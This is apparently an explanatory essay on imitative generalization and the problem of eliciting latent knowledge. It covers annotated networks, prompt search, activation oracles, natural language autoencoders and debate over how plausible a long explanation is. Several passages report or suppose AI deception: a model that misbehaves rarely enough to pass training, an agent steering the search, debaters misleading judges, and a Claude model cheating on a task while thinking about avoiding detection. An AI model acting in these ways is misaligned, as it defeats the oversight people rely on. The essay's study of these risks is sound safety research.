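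*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) shows that a convincing explanation can distort judgment when nobody has to use it. The researchers asked AI models to judge answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation. In a test on a new set of images, explanations lowered the judges' performance by 22.7 percentage points. People might respond differently from AI models, but rewarding an oracle for sounding right would train it to produce this kind of explanation.

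Sanghyeon Seo, another commenter, described the difference in terms of what each model learns to do. One model learns to find good explanations and another learns to predict people's guesses, so neither earns a reward for predicting the future correctly. Seo gives the example of two past battles, in which 50 soldiers beat 5 and 150 beat 15. The next battle will be 50 against 10. Three explanations fit the past perfectly:

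- The larger side wins.
- A side with an even number of soldiers beats a side with an odd number.
- A side wins if it is exactly ten times as large as the other.

Only the first predicts a winner in the next battle. The other two leave the outcome to chance, because 50 and 10 are both even and 50 is only five times 10. People consider the first far more plausible, so the search would choose it.

Barnes's answer covers only the parts of Z that people use on D. If D contains no greyhounds, a false description of greyhounds in the guidebook does not lower the likelihood, so only the human prior can count against it. A separate difficulty is that people may be unable to judge how plausible a very long Z is.

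### What the networks still have to generalize

The final model is still a neural network with a prior, so one reader of Christiano's essay asked whether the method only moves the problem to how the network predicts people's answers. Christiano replied that developers can collect human answers to as many random questions from D\* as they like, so the network faces only an IID task. In the husky example, people with the guidebook label some of the photos taken on grass, and the final model learns from those labels. The people have already used the guidebook to generalize from snow to grass. If anybody doubts one of the model's labels, a person with the guidebook can check it.

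Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, objected that a model could still fail too rarely for training to reveal it. Suppose people answer 10,000 questions and the model then answers 100,000 more from the same source. If the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving a catastrophic answer to each question, it has about a 90% chance of getting through training without giving one, and then about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Evan Hubinger, also a safety researcher, agreed, saying that enough random samples would eventually make the model's behaviour correct, but that training on a limited number could still produce a deceptive model that misbehaves some of the time.

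Christiano accepted the objection and wrote that "you still only get a bound on average quality". For example, if a model makes no errors on 10,000 fresh test questions, the developers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That still allows about 30 errors over the next 100,000 questions, and a single error could lose the diamond.

Christiano argued that the method would still be a large improvement. Developers can look for rare failures with adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make a model fail and then train it on those inputs. This is useless if nobody can recognise a failure, as with a theft that people cannot detect. With a good Z, people could recognise such a failure. Christiano aimed to reduce the problem to this kind of search. He also acknowledged that real questions change between training and use, and that a final model for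 images could still be fooled by deliberately altered pictures.

Another commenter, Chantiel, raised a problem with the neural networks that developers use to model the human prior and search for Z. If training can produce an agent with its own goals, one might arise in these networks and steer the search towards a Z that suits it. The agent would have a reason to make that Z look as safe as possible, and more human answers from D\* would not solve this problem.

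Even without such an agent, the search could undo the benefit of using a person's prior. Barnes told AXRP that one excellent candidate for Z is an instruction to copy the output of a large neural network. Suppose this instruction leads people to give each of the 200 correct labels a probability of 0.999. It would then score higher than the wolf-like dog rule unless people consider it more than 23,000 times less plausible. They may have no reason to, since large networks often label photos correctly. People would then copy the network's answers on D\*, and the network's prior would again determine how it generalizes.

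Barnes wants a way of writing Z in which any structure that people could understand scores better than an instruction to trust a black box. In 2021 Barnes knew of no version that seemed likely to work. A commenter also knew of no empirical work on imitative generalization when responding to *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, a 2026 experiment that searches for readable instructions instead of adjusting a network's weights.

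## What form the explanation takes and how it is found

Barnes wants a form of Z that can hold everything a neural network could learn from the data, that a search can find, and that people can use. An instruction to copy a large network would hold the knowledge and be easy to find, but people would learn nothing from it. Christiano and Barnes considered several other forms, from a few pages of text to a neural network with labeled parts.

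### From a few pages to a library

An explanation that is a few pages of text is the easiest to use, because one person can read it all and apply it to every question. But Christiano saw that an explanation this short would limit the quality of the predictions. Somebody who reads a short briefing and then makes forecasts will probably do worse than somebody who has practised on past cases for years. He wants the final model to do at least as well as a network trained directly on D when the questions resemble those in D.

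Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Barnes thinks explaining in writing how to recognise a dog breed is probably much harder than showing examples. Labellers who check photos against a list of written features may do worse than people who recognise the breed intuitively. Diagrams would help with dogs, because people are very good at interpreting pictures. Barnes is less sure what would help people follow instructions about how proteins fold.

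If Z becomes as long as a library, AI helpers can find the relevant parts. Christiano imagines two models debating what to predict about a question, assuming that everything in Z is true. One might cite a paragraph about wolf-like dogs and the other a paragraph about sheepdogs, and the labeller would read only those two. Z can then be far longer than anything a person could read, but the prediction also depends on the debate, because a passage that would settle the question doesn't help if neither model cites it.

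### Text too long to write down

Christiano also considers a Z that is trillions of words long. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 7,600 years to read one trillion words. Another model would produce any part of this text on request, outputting word i when given the number i, so no one would need to write it out in full.

He doubts that one long string of words would work and prefers a tree. A complex object at the top refers to slightly simpler objects, which refer to simpler ones still, until the pieces are simple enough for a person to read. If every object refers to ten others, twelve steps lead to a trillion pieces, but a reader who wants one fact follows only one path, and the model has to unpack only one step at a time.

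Developers can't edit a text they never have in full, so Christiano proposes giving the model a short list of numbers as an extra input. Each setting of the numbers would make the model produce a different enormous text, and the developers would search over the numbers. A person couldn't interpret the resulting list, and the readable Z would exist only as the text the model could produce from it.

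The commenter jon_crescent objected that such a Z could bring back the problem that imitative generalization was meant to solve. The method is supposed to avoid using neural networks on questions unlike those in their training data. But people who cannot read Z without help must depend on helpers, which are neural networks. Helpers that had learned to find useful passages for photos of huskies on snow would have to generalize out of distribution to find the right passages for a husky on grass. The objection would not apply if people could use a compressed version of D unaided, as they can use the laws of physics to predict the movements of planets.

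Christiano replied that developers should never train helpers on D and then run them on D\*. They can train separate helpers for D\*, or train the same ones on questions from both. Both options are possible because the helpers learn from human judgments and don't need the correct answers. The model that produces Z shouldn't receive unfamiliar requests either. If a passage of Z were used only on D\*, the helpers that assess Z's plausibility would have a reason to look it up during training, to show that Z was needlessly complex.

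The commenter accepted the point about training but asked why the helpers could not consult D itself. Christiano answered that they would still have to work out what to do with D, and do it at least as well as an ordinary network does. Another reason, which jon_crescent suggested, is efficiency. If Z is much smaller than D, the search only has to do the demanding work of processing the data once, and the helpers can reuse the result for every question.

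Christiano's reply removes the shift from D to D\*, but it makes the method depend more heavily on amplification or debate. Nobody knows the correct answers to the questions in D\*, so if the helpers tend to lead people to wrong conclusions there, training them on more of those questions will not correct the tendency.

### A network with labelled parts

In another version, Z is a neural network together with annotations that describe what its parts do. For example, neuron 327 might be labeled as indicating dog ears, and the final neuron as indicating a husky. The search adjusts the network's weights and the annotations together to find a combination that people find plausible and that helps them predict the labels in D. Developers could start from a network already trained on D, which would contain detectors for many useful features.

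Barnes explains the advantage by imagining a blind person who has to label the dog photos. A written Z would have to explain how to calculate the edges and then the shapes in each image from its pixels. An annotated network does these calculations itself. The labeller learns that the detectors for pointed ears and a fluffy coat are active and the one for floppy ears is not, and can then reason about dogs. Parts of the network, such as the ear detector, can remain black boxes, so the text can be much shorter. People who want to know whether a thief has tampered with the vault's camera are in a similar position, because they cannot follow every voltage but could use a detector for corrupted memory.

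The annotations may be wrong, however. A snow detector labelled "husky" gives the right answer on every photo in D. People who take the label as given will predict well, so the likelihood will not reveal the mistake. Barnes relies on the human prior to catch it. Somebody who inspects the network might see that detecting snow is enough to activate the "husky" detector, without any contribution from the ears, tail or coat, and reject the annotation as implausible. This check works only if enough of the other annotations are right. If the parts that respond to white ground are labelled "pale fur", for example, the connection to "husky" looks sensible.

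An experiment on small networks gives some support to the idea that people can predict how a network will generalize by examining its internals. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 networks to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, the brackets were either correctly nested, as in `(())`, or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could get every training answer right by checking the nesting or by counting. The two rules give different answers on strings such as `)(`, where the numbers match but the nesting is wrong.

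The researchers looked at the networks' attention heads, which control how much each symbol in a string influences the result. Some heads tracked nesting errors in familiar strings, and networks with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings too. But when the researchers switched heads off, they found that some had been suppressing the rule. An annotation such as "this head enforces correct nesting" could therefore have led people to the right prediction while misdescribing what the head did.

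Real networks have far more parts to label. For years, many researchers believed that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers misread this evidence and can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. In a model with the same size and training data but later improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons are.

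In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether such neurons are useful in language models. They chose neurons partly by automated descriptions of what activates each one, then used the neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

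These results suggest that many parts of a network can have useful labels. To serve as Z, the labels would also need to capture together everything the network uses to make its predictions. EleutherAI, a research group, describes a way to test this. A language model reads each feature's label and predicts how active the feature should be, and the researchers put these predictions back into the original network. If the labels were complete, the network would behave almost as before. One obstacle is that the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's activity into features, cannot reconstruct that activity perfectly, so some information is lost even before the predictions are put in.

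### Microscope AI and "Z is weights"

The annotated network is closely related to Microscope AI, a proposal Evan Hubinger described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long discussions with Olah, an interpretability researcher. Developers would train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge to help people do a task, rather than ever using the network itself to do it. They would not have to deploy anything resembling an agent, and before relying on the knowledge, they could check the network for concepts that generalize badly or parts that pursue goals of their own.

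Barnes gives OpenAI's Microscope as an example of what people might study. It contains several kinds of visualisation for every significant neuron in a set of image networks, and the team that built it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart. Microscope AI first trains a network and then extracts something people can understand, whereas imitative generalization searches directly among things people can understand. In Barnes's version of imitative generalization, the labellers also run the annotated network on new photos. Both proposals need a human-understandable version of the network's knowledge to exist, which Barnes regards as a key challenge for each.

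About a year after his original essay, Christiano had moved away from the idea of a vast text. He reasoned that a trained network's weights are already a compressed record of D. Since Z only has to compete with that network, he expected Z to be roughly the same size. He also thought a competitive Z "has to look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network". He said this seemed really hard and might in some sense only restate the original problem. Geoffrey Irving reached a similar view in *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022), writing that "Z-is-weights is a likely endpoint".

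If they are right, imitative generalization becomes hard to distinguish from Microscope AI. The appeal of imitative generalization was that people could read Z, but if Z has the structure of a trained network, people must first make it readable. The vault's owner would again need to interpret the predictor's internal computation to learn about the diamond. Christiano concentrated on whether people could use a Z of this size if they had plenty of time to study it, and set aside the further problem that their time is limited.

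Two leading interpretability teams have since moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more direct work on safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. These decisions reflect how hard a full account has been to produce and how urgent other work has become. They do not show that a full account is impossible, and Cammarata's essay argues for more optimism.

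### Searching over text

In 2020 and 2021, even a short text seemed hard to optimise. Gradient descent makes tiny adjustments to all of a network's weights at once, but words cannot change by tiny amounts. A search that replaces "fluffy" with "tall" in the husky guidebook can measure whether the score improved, but it gets little guidance about which other words to change. Christiano pointed out that imitative generalization needs to be nearly as easy as training a network directly on D, even though developers have to find Z and train a model of people's answers at the same time.

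He proposed letting people guide the search. They would write hypotheses or suggest changes to the current Z, and the developers would train a model to imitate these suggestions. The search would then cover the kinds of explanation that people might think of, and would ignore most strings of characters. Barnes suggested that labellers could propose descriptions of what different breeds look like. Christiano hoped that human exploration would be easy to imitate, and that searching among the imitated suggestions would be easier than searching among neural networks. The model of people's answers would have to be accurate only for explanations close to the current one.

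By 2025, general-purpose language models could already propose such changes. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that improves written instructions for an AI system without changing its weights:

1. The method tries an instruction on a few examples and records the system's reasoning, its output and its score.
2. A language model reads this record, along with any written feedback such as an error message, and revises the instruction.
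3. If the new version scores higher on the same examples, the method adds it to a pool and tests it on a separate set.
4. The method picks the next instruction to revise from those that do best on at least one example, and favours those that do best on many.
5. When the budget runs out, it returns the instruction with the highest average score.

The fourth step keeps an instruction that solves a few difficult cases even if its average score is low. A later revision may keep what worked in those cases and improve the rest.

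In one task, the system had to answer questions that required two searches for documents. The original instruction was one line telling it to produce a search query. The optimised version is about a page long and tells the system to look for what the first search missed and to avoid paraphrasing the question. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about a larger region, the system should search for the region. Across six tasks, Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA did 6% better on average than a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts the weights, and needed up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

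This carries out much of the search that Christiano wanted, at least for texts of about a page. It searches over readable explanations and requires each one to be useful on known examples. But a language model reads the explanations instead of a person, and it may combine them with knowledge that is not in the text.

GEPA's objective also has no human prior. The snow rule would beat a sensible description of huskies if it scored slightly higher. The language model's own prior influences which revisions it proposes, but once two instructions are in the pool, GEPA compares them only by score. People can comment on individual outputs, but nobody judges whether the finished instruction is plausible. The method would be much closer to Barnes's procedure if developers added such a judgment to the score and had people use the winning instruction to answer new questions.

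### Turning internal activity into text

GEPA finds instructions that improve a system's performance. Other methods try to put into words what a model already represents. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state as it processes text. The researchers used about a million training examples. An oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours to train on one high-end graphics processor, and one for a model with 70 billion took 90 hours on a newer type.

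An activation oracle is a reporter in the ELK sense, and as with other reporters, researchers can train it only on questions whose answers they know, such as questions about the text that the model being studied has just read. For anything else, they depend on how the oracle generalizes. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts after further training, and distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether an oracle can put it into words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Oracles also answer each question separately, so people have no single explanation to judge once and then use for every question.

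Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short text. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to recover h. The researchers train both to minimise the squared distance between h and the reconstruction, and measure success as

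1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from its mean).

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the mean. The trained pairs score between 0.6 and 0.8.

The explanations can help people find things they would otherwise miss. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which questions had been translated into English but their answers had not. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes another case, in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task and the explanations indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection.

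As in imitative generalization, a text scores well only if a reader can use it. But here the reader is another neural network, and nothing in the reconstruction objective requires the text to be readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep it readable by first training the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude and then adding a penalty based on KL divergence. The penalty resembles a prior, but it favours text like the verbalizer's early output rather than what a person would consider likely. The explanations often get the theme right but the details wrong. For a passage about a royal dynasty, they might name a king the passage never mentions.

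*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested how much the reconstruction score helps keep the explanations accurate. Using a language model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers trained one pair of models on normal summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Claude then judged whether the claims in the explanations were true of the original passages.

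| | Started from normal summaries | Started from false summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Final reconstruction score | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Accurate claims before reconstruction training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accurate claims afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two pairs reconstruct the activations almost equally well, even though more than 99% of the second pair's claims are false. Reconstruction training also made the normal explanations less accurate. The researchers used a small model and relatively little data. Explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 were considerably better: 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were judged accurate. That model's reconstruction score was only 0.61, so a higher score does not guarantee more accurate text.

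The researchers suggest two reasons why false explanations can work. First, the false claims may follow patterns that the reconstructor learns to decode, so that a false statement about cookery comes to indicate a passage about dogs. Imitative generalization has some protection against such a code, because people using the text would take the statement literally and predict badly. Second, a few accurate words may carry most of the information. Nearly all the explanations, including the false ones, quote the end of the passage correctly, and a pair trained only on the paragraph about that ending still scored 0.67. Human readers would not prevent this second problem, because the likelihood does not penalise false parts of Z that people don't need for predicting D.

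In December 2026, Lindsey described a growing concern that developers will catch fewer problems by reading what models write, because more of the models' reasoning happens internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. Tools that turn activations into text could help even if they miss some misbehaviour, because developers can use them alongside other safeguards. Imitative generalization needs more reliable text, because people would assume Z is true when answering every question, so a false statement in it could affect many of their answers.

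## Can a person judge how plausible a huge explanation is?

Imitative generalization needs an estimate of how plausible people find Z, but nobody can read a Z as long as a library. Richard Ngo raised two objections in the comments on Barnes's post. First, people are very bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, which Ngo considers the main reason we need science. Second, Z will contain many big claims, and Ngo had no idea how to assign a prior to all of them together, even in theory. Scoring the parts separately and combining the scores may not work, because the parts can interact in arbitrarily complicated ways.

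Barnes agreed that people are not great at assigning priors, but replied that we have nothing better than the best judgment of a person with AI helpers. If that person thought a neural network's prior was better than their own, they could use the network's. Barnes thought that science mainly adds data, and that scientists still need a prior to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit the data.

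This is a good reason to prefer a human prior, but it doesn't show that a human prior is good enough. If the prior is wrong about a part of Z that D doesn't test, such as a description of greyhounds when D contains no greyhounds, the data can't correct the mistake.

Barnes's reply to the second objection was that people don't need to calculate the prior of Z. With AI helpers, they could just say whether a change makes Z more or less plausible. Barnes was unsure how much of an obstacle would remain.

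### Judging one change at a time

Comparing two versions of Z does simplify the problem. If somebody adds a claim c to Z, the change in the log prior is

log Prior(Z and c) − log Prior(Z) = log P(c | Z).

The person no longer has to estimate the probability of the whole library, only the probability of c if everything else in the library is true. Suppose c is "huskies are closely related to wolves" and people give it a probability of 90%. Adding c lowers the log prior by about 0.1, unless Z already contains the same claim elsewhere, in which case the log prior barely changes. Helpers can search for such a passage, but their task is harder if the plausibility of c depends on a thousand passages that each matter slightly.

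Knowing only whether a change makes an explanation more or less plausible is not enough either, because the search has to weigh plausibility against fit. In the example with 200 husky photos, the dog rule had to be about 3,800 times as plausible as the snow rule to overcome the snow rule's better fit. If every person prefers the dog rule, we can't tell from their comparisons whether they consider it 100 times or a million times as plausible. Christiano suggested asking people for the ratio of the two priors, which would provide this information if people could estimate it.

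Small errors also add up. Suppose the search reaches its final Z through 10,000 changes, and people overestimate the probability of each new claim by 1%. The log prior would then be about 100 too high, and people would consider Z roughly 10⁴³ times more plausible than they should. Random errors would partly cancel, but a search for high scores favours changes that people overrate.

Barnes told AXRP that people could also get help from a debate between two AIs about the prior of each candidate Z. One AI could point to a particular passage and argue that it is unreasonable. This works well when a passage is absurd by itself, but a text can be impossible even when every sentence in it is reasonable. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, the claim that any given ticket will lose has a probability of 99%, but the claim that all 100 will lose has a probability of zero.

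### From huskies to tomatoes

If Z contains a thousand claims, each 99% likely, and the claims are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If the claims are a thousand ways of saying the same thing, the probability is still 99%. If they conflict as the lottery claims do, it is zero. The probability that all of Z is true can therefore be anything from zero to 99%, depending on how the claims relate to one another.

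Irving examines this problem in *Learning the smooth prior*. He assumes that Z would be a network that produces statements on request, likely with a probability attached to each. People would also need to ask it what its terms mean, since whether "a husky is a large, fluffy dog" is true depends on what counts as fluffy. He finds it at least plausible that people could assign probabilities to single statements like this one, but he doesn't see how they could combine those probabilities into one for Z.

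His example begins with four statements about huskies that differ only slightly. The first describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks rather like a wolf. The second says "very similar to a wolf" instead, the third also changes "large" to "big", and the fourth says that huskies are closely related to wolves. If each has a probability of 90%, the probability of all four is also about 90%, because they are nearly always true or false together. Adding the unrelated statement that tomatoes are usually red, also at 90%, lowers the joint probability to about 81%. Treating all five as independent would give about 59%. With a hundred wordings of the husky claim, the same mistake would give about 0.003% instead of 90%, so the search would heavily penalise a guidebook merely for repetition.

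This problem is hard to fix by sorting the statements into groups, counting each group once, and treating different groups as independent. In Irving's example, it should be possible to move from the husky statement to the tomato statement in small steps, because networks typically represent statements as points in a continuous space. Each statement would be closely related to the next, while the first and last would be almost independent. Any boundary between groups would therefore separate two statements with nearly the same meaning.

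Bowman and colleagues (2015) produced paths like this with a real network in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, although the steps were not always smooth. One path went directly from "i can't do it" to "i can do it". A Z that included both as true would have a probability of zero, which is one reason to attach probabilities to the statements.

The example also rules out the assumption that each statement depends on only a few others. Taking smaller steps adds more statements that are closely related to the first. The number of these related statements is limited, because there are only finitely many sentences of a given length, but it could easily be in the hundreds.

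### A few claims at a time

Irving still hopes that some simpler structure exists. One version, which he calls the n-way assumption, is that the probability of Z can be computed from the probabilities of all sets of n statements. If n were 3, people would only have to judge three statements at once.

Some systems with many related parts work this way. One is the Wiener process, a mathematical model of a particle that moves at random as molecules hit it. The particle's positions at any two moments are related, but someone who knows where it was at noon can't predict its afternoon path any better by also knowing its morning path. The probabilities of its positions at pairs of moments therefore determine the probability of every possible path. Irving's intuition is that people could similarly choose a few statements that isolate how two others depend on each other, but he says he has no clear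 way to do this.

A fair four-sided die shows that the assumption, taken literally, is false for pairs. The table compares two sets of three claims about one roll. The claim {1,2} means that the die landed on 1 or 2.

| | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each claim | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of any two together | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Probability of all three together | 0 | 1/4 |

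No roll makes all three claims in the first set true, but a roll of 1 makes all three in the second set true. The probabilities for single claims and pairs are the same in both sets, so no calculation from them alone can give the correct probability that all three claims are true in both cases.

Judging larger sets of claims does not remove the problem. If someone tosses ten fair coins, they can make ten claims, each that a different coin landed heads. They can then add an eleventh claim, either that the number of heads is even or that it is odd. Either way, any ten of the eleven claims have a joint probability of 1/1,024. All eleven together also have a probability of 1/1,024 if the last claim is "even", but zero if it is "odd". The same construction works for any number of coins, so for every n there are cases in which judging n claims at a time is not enough.

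The error can also be enormous. *The Maximal Probability that k-wise Independent Bits are All 1* (2008) considers n events, each with a probability of 1/3, any three of which are independent. If a thousand such events were fully independent, the probability that all of them occur would be about 10⁻⁴⁷⁷. When only every group of three has to be independent, that probability can be on the order of 1/n, or one in a thousand. A person who checked every group of three could not tell the two cases apart.

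*Computing the probability of intersection* (Barvinok, 2025) gives conditions under which a version of Irving's hope is true. Suppose each claim depends on a few independent underlying facts and shares them with only a few other claims, and every claim is very unlikely to be false. Then judgments about small groups of claims are enough to determine, to any chosen accuracy, the probability that all the claims are true. The required group size grows only with the logarithm of the number of claims. For an error of 1%, going from a million claims to a billion would increase the group size by less than half.

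However, the theorem's conditions are demanding. If each claim depends on two underlying facts and shares them with at most five other claims, the theorem applies only when each claim has less than about a 1 in 11 million chance of being false. Barvinok thinks this limit could probably be relaxed. But the bound on the group size grows exponentially with the number of related claims, and Irving's path from huskies to tomatoes suggests there may be many of them.

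If the claims can depend on one another in any way, the groups must be much larger. Barvinok cites a result by Linial and Nisan on estimating the probability that at least one of n events occurs, such as at least one claim in Z being false. In general, a good estimate requires groups of about √n events, or 1,000 claims at a time if Z has a million. Even that may not give a useful prior. If Z almost certainly contains a false claim, a tiny error in estimating that probability can be huge relative to the small probability that every claim is true.

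The judgments are also hard to use. When they leave several answers possible, developers would want the narrowest range that fits the judgments. *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (2026) proves that finding this range for the probability that at least one event occurs is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of notoriously difficult problems. The proof covers the general case, but particular kinds of Z might be easier.

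### Debating the probability of Z

Rohin Shah, one of Irving's co-authors, was not convinced that this needed anything new, and sketched how an ordinary debate could settle the probability of a long text. Suppose one AI says that Z has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. It splits the text in half and gives the first half 10⁻¹³ and the second half, assuming the first is true, 10⁻¹⁷. The other AI agrees about the first half but gives the second 10⁻¹¹, so it says that Z has a probability of 10⁻²⁴. They split the second half again and continue until they disagree about a single sentence. With a million sentences, this takes about 20 rounds. A person then judges a claim such as "'A husky is a type of dog' has a probability of 99%, and nothing else in Z changes that."

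The splitting is mathematically sound, because the probability of a text is the probability of its first part times the probability of the rest if the first part is true. Irving replied that the person at the end still considers only one or two statements, so the method seems to rely on the n-way assumption with n = 2. Shah answered that the person could not immediately judge a sentence given everything else in Z, so the debate would have to continue, with both AIs quoting from the rest of the text. He asked whether ordinary debates wouldn't fail for the same reason if that were impossible. Irving said debate could work for some questions and not others. Neither of them knew what such a debate would look like, and Irving took this as some evidence that a suitable method may not exist or would at least take work to find.

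The die shows what could go wrong at the last step. Suppose Z contains the claims {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, and a dishonest debater wants the judge to accept it. The debater says that the third claim has a probability of 1/2, and that neither the first claim nor the second changes this. Each statement is true. A judge who checks them one by one will conclude that the three claims have a 1/8 probability of all being true, although they cannot all be true. If the third claim is {1,4}, the same argument gives 1/8, but the correct answer is 1/4. A debater could therefore use this argument to make a bad explanation look possible or a good one look less likely than it is.

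With a die, an honest opponent can easily respond by listing the four outcomes. Responding is much harder if the conflict emerges only from thousands of claims about transistors and cameras. This resembles an obfuscated argument, in which even a capable opponent cannot locate the flaw.

Irving points out that people already deal with this problem by framing an argument around a small set of statements whose relationships they can think through. A dishonest debater can exploit this by choosing the set. For instance, the debater could present many versions of one doubtful claim as if they were independent, to persuade the judge that a sound explanation is extremely unlikely.

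An AI can also deceive a judge when each debate covers only part of the subject. Suppose the vault's camera failed because of exactly one of 1,000 possible faults. In each of 100 debates, an AI discusses a different ten faults and says there is a 90% chance that the cause is among them. Each debate may seem reasonable by itself, but the probabilities add up to 9,000%. Irving calls this lying "via normalization", because the probabilities of all the alternatives should add up to 100%.

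Irving thinks imitative generalization might improve on debate here. To estimate the prior of Z, people and their helpers would have to sample claims from all over Z and check whether the total probability is too high. If it were, training could lower the probabilities. Irving had started writing with the idea that the best version of imitative generalization might be just a form of debate with cross-examination, but this possible advantage made him doubt it.

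The same check could find contradictions between answers to different questions. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, assuming for the sake of argument that its economics is right. Government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it does not. An AI could recommend stimulus in one debate and a higher minimum wage in another without contradicting itself in either. Evan Hubinger, the third author, suggests letting a debater cite what its opponent would have said about another question. This would reveal the contradiction about supply, but it would not help with an inconsistency that involved too many answers to show to a person.

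### How much error is tolerable?

Shah saw three ways to rescue the n-way assumption. The first is to show that it is true, or to prevent debaters from using it where it fails. The second is to accept that some misleading arguments exist but argue that a slightly wrong prior does little harm. The third is to increase n as AI systems become more capable, so that they are always unlikely to find a misleading argument.

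The second is reasonable for small errors. An error of 0.1 in the log prior would not have changed the result in either husky example, and evidence from D can correct larger ones. But judging too few claims at a time can produce errors of any size, and D may not test the parts of Z that matter most on new questions. The third would eventually require people to judge more claims at once than they can think through.

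Irving preferred a weaker form of the first, though he was also unsure that the method would work at all. He argued that even if an assumption is slightly false, a sufficiently intelligent AI may not be able to exploit the error without limit. For example, computers round off most numbers, but for some calculations mathematicians can prove that the effect of rounding stays within a fixed bound whatever the input, so even a very intelligent AI could not find an input that exceeds it. If people understood how the n-way assumption fails, they could add a suitable safety margin.

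Nobody has a comparable bound for judgments about plausibility. The results on groups of three show that no small margin covers every possible case, so a bound would have to depend on a special property of the explanations the search considers. One approach would be to classify the patterns of dependence that mislead people and exclude those patterns from Z. Another would be to prove that whenever such a pattern misleads a judge, an opponent can expose it with a much simpler argument.

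Christiano hopes that amplification or debate could reproduce the structure of a network's reasoning almost exactly, but Irving doubts that this is practical. Irving would prefer a system that reports uncertainty when it cannot settle a question, and hopes that it could settle enough questions to be useful. He later added that if the errors are larger than the safety margins, something else would have to solve ELK, so that people could restrict the AI to acting on knowledge they can interpret.

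The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, raises a related question in its research agenda about consistency training, which trains a model to make its answers agree with one another instead of with human labels. Existing methods work well when each question has obvious variants to compare it with, but in general a model would have to discover which other questions matter. Citing Irving and his co-authors, AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* describes it as "unknown" whether, in practice, answers that are consistent within every subset of a fixed size are also consistent overall.

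Checking parts of a huge explanation separately is not enough, in principle, to judge the whole. Imagine 1,000 people in a circle and, for each person, the statement that they are taller than the next. Any 999 of these statements could be true together, but all 1,000 could not. AISI is asking whether such cases arise often enough in practice to matter. An answer based on today's models might not apply to imitative generalization, because a search over many versions of the explanation, Z, could find inconsistencies that are rare in ordinary use.

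### Can a model supply the human prior?

Barnes's procedure trains a model to predict people's judgments of plausibility. If language models already had priors like people's, developers might need to collect far fewer of these judgments. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested whether GPT-4 has such priors, using a method psychologists had developed for people.

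In one task, Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. They then picked a random age between 1 and that prediction, gave it as another man's current age, and asked again. After enough rounds, the starting age no longer matters. If the model combines its prior with each new age by Bayes's rule and draws its answer at random from the resulting probabilities, the distribution of its predictions converges to its prior. They ran this procedure 100 times, with 12 rounds each time.

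Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4's priors resembled human ones for the strength of causes, the bias of a coin and several everyday quantities, such as the running times of films. For the coin, GPT-4 favoured values close to 0 or 1, as people do. The human results were available only as figures in earlier papers, so Zhu and Griffiths compared the distributions by eye.

People and GPT-4 differed most clearly in their predictions of how long pharaohs reigned. People overestimate this because they apply modern expectations about lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's predictions were more appropriate. That makes GPT-4 more useful for most purposes, but developers who used it in place of people would get a neural network's prior instead of the human one. Barnes would allow people to adopt a network's prior if they judged it better, but they would need some way to tell when it was.

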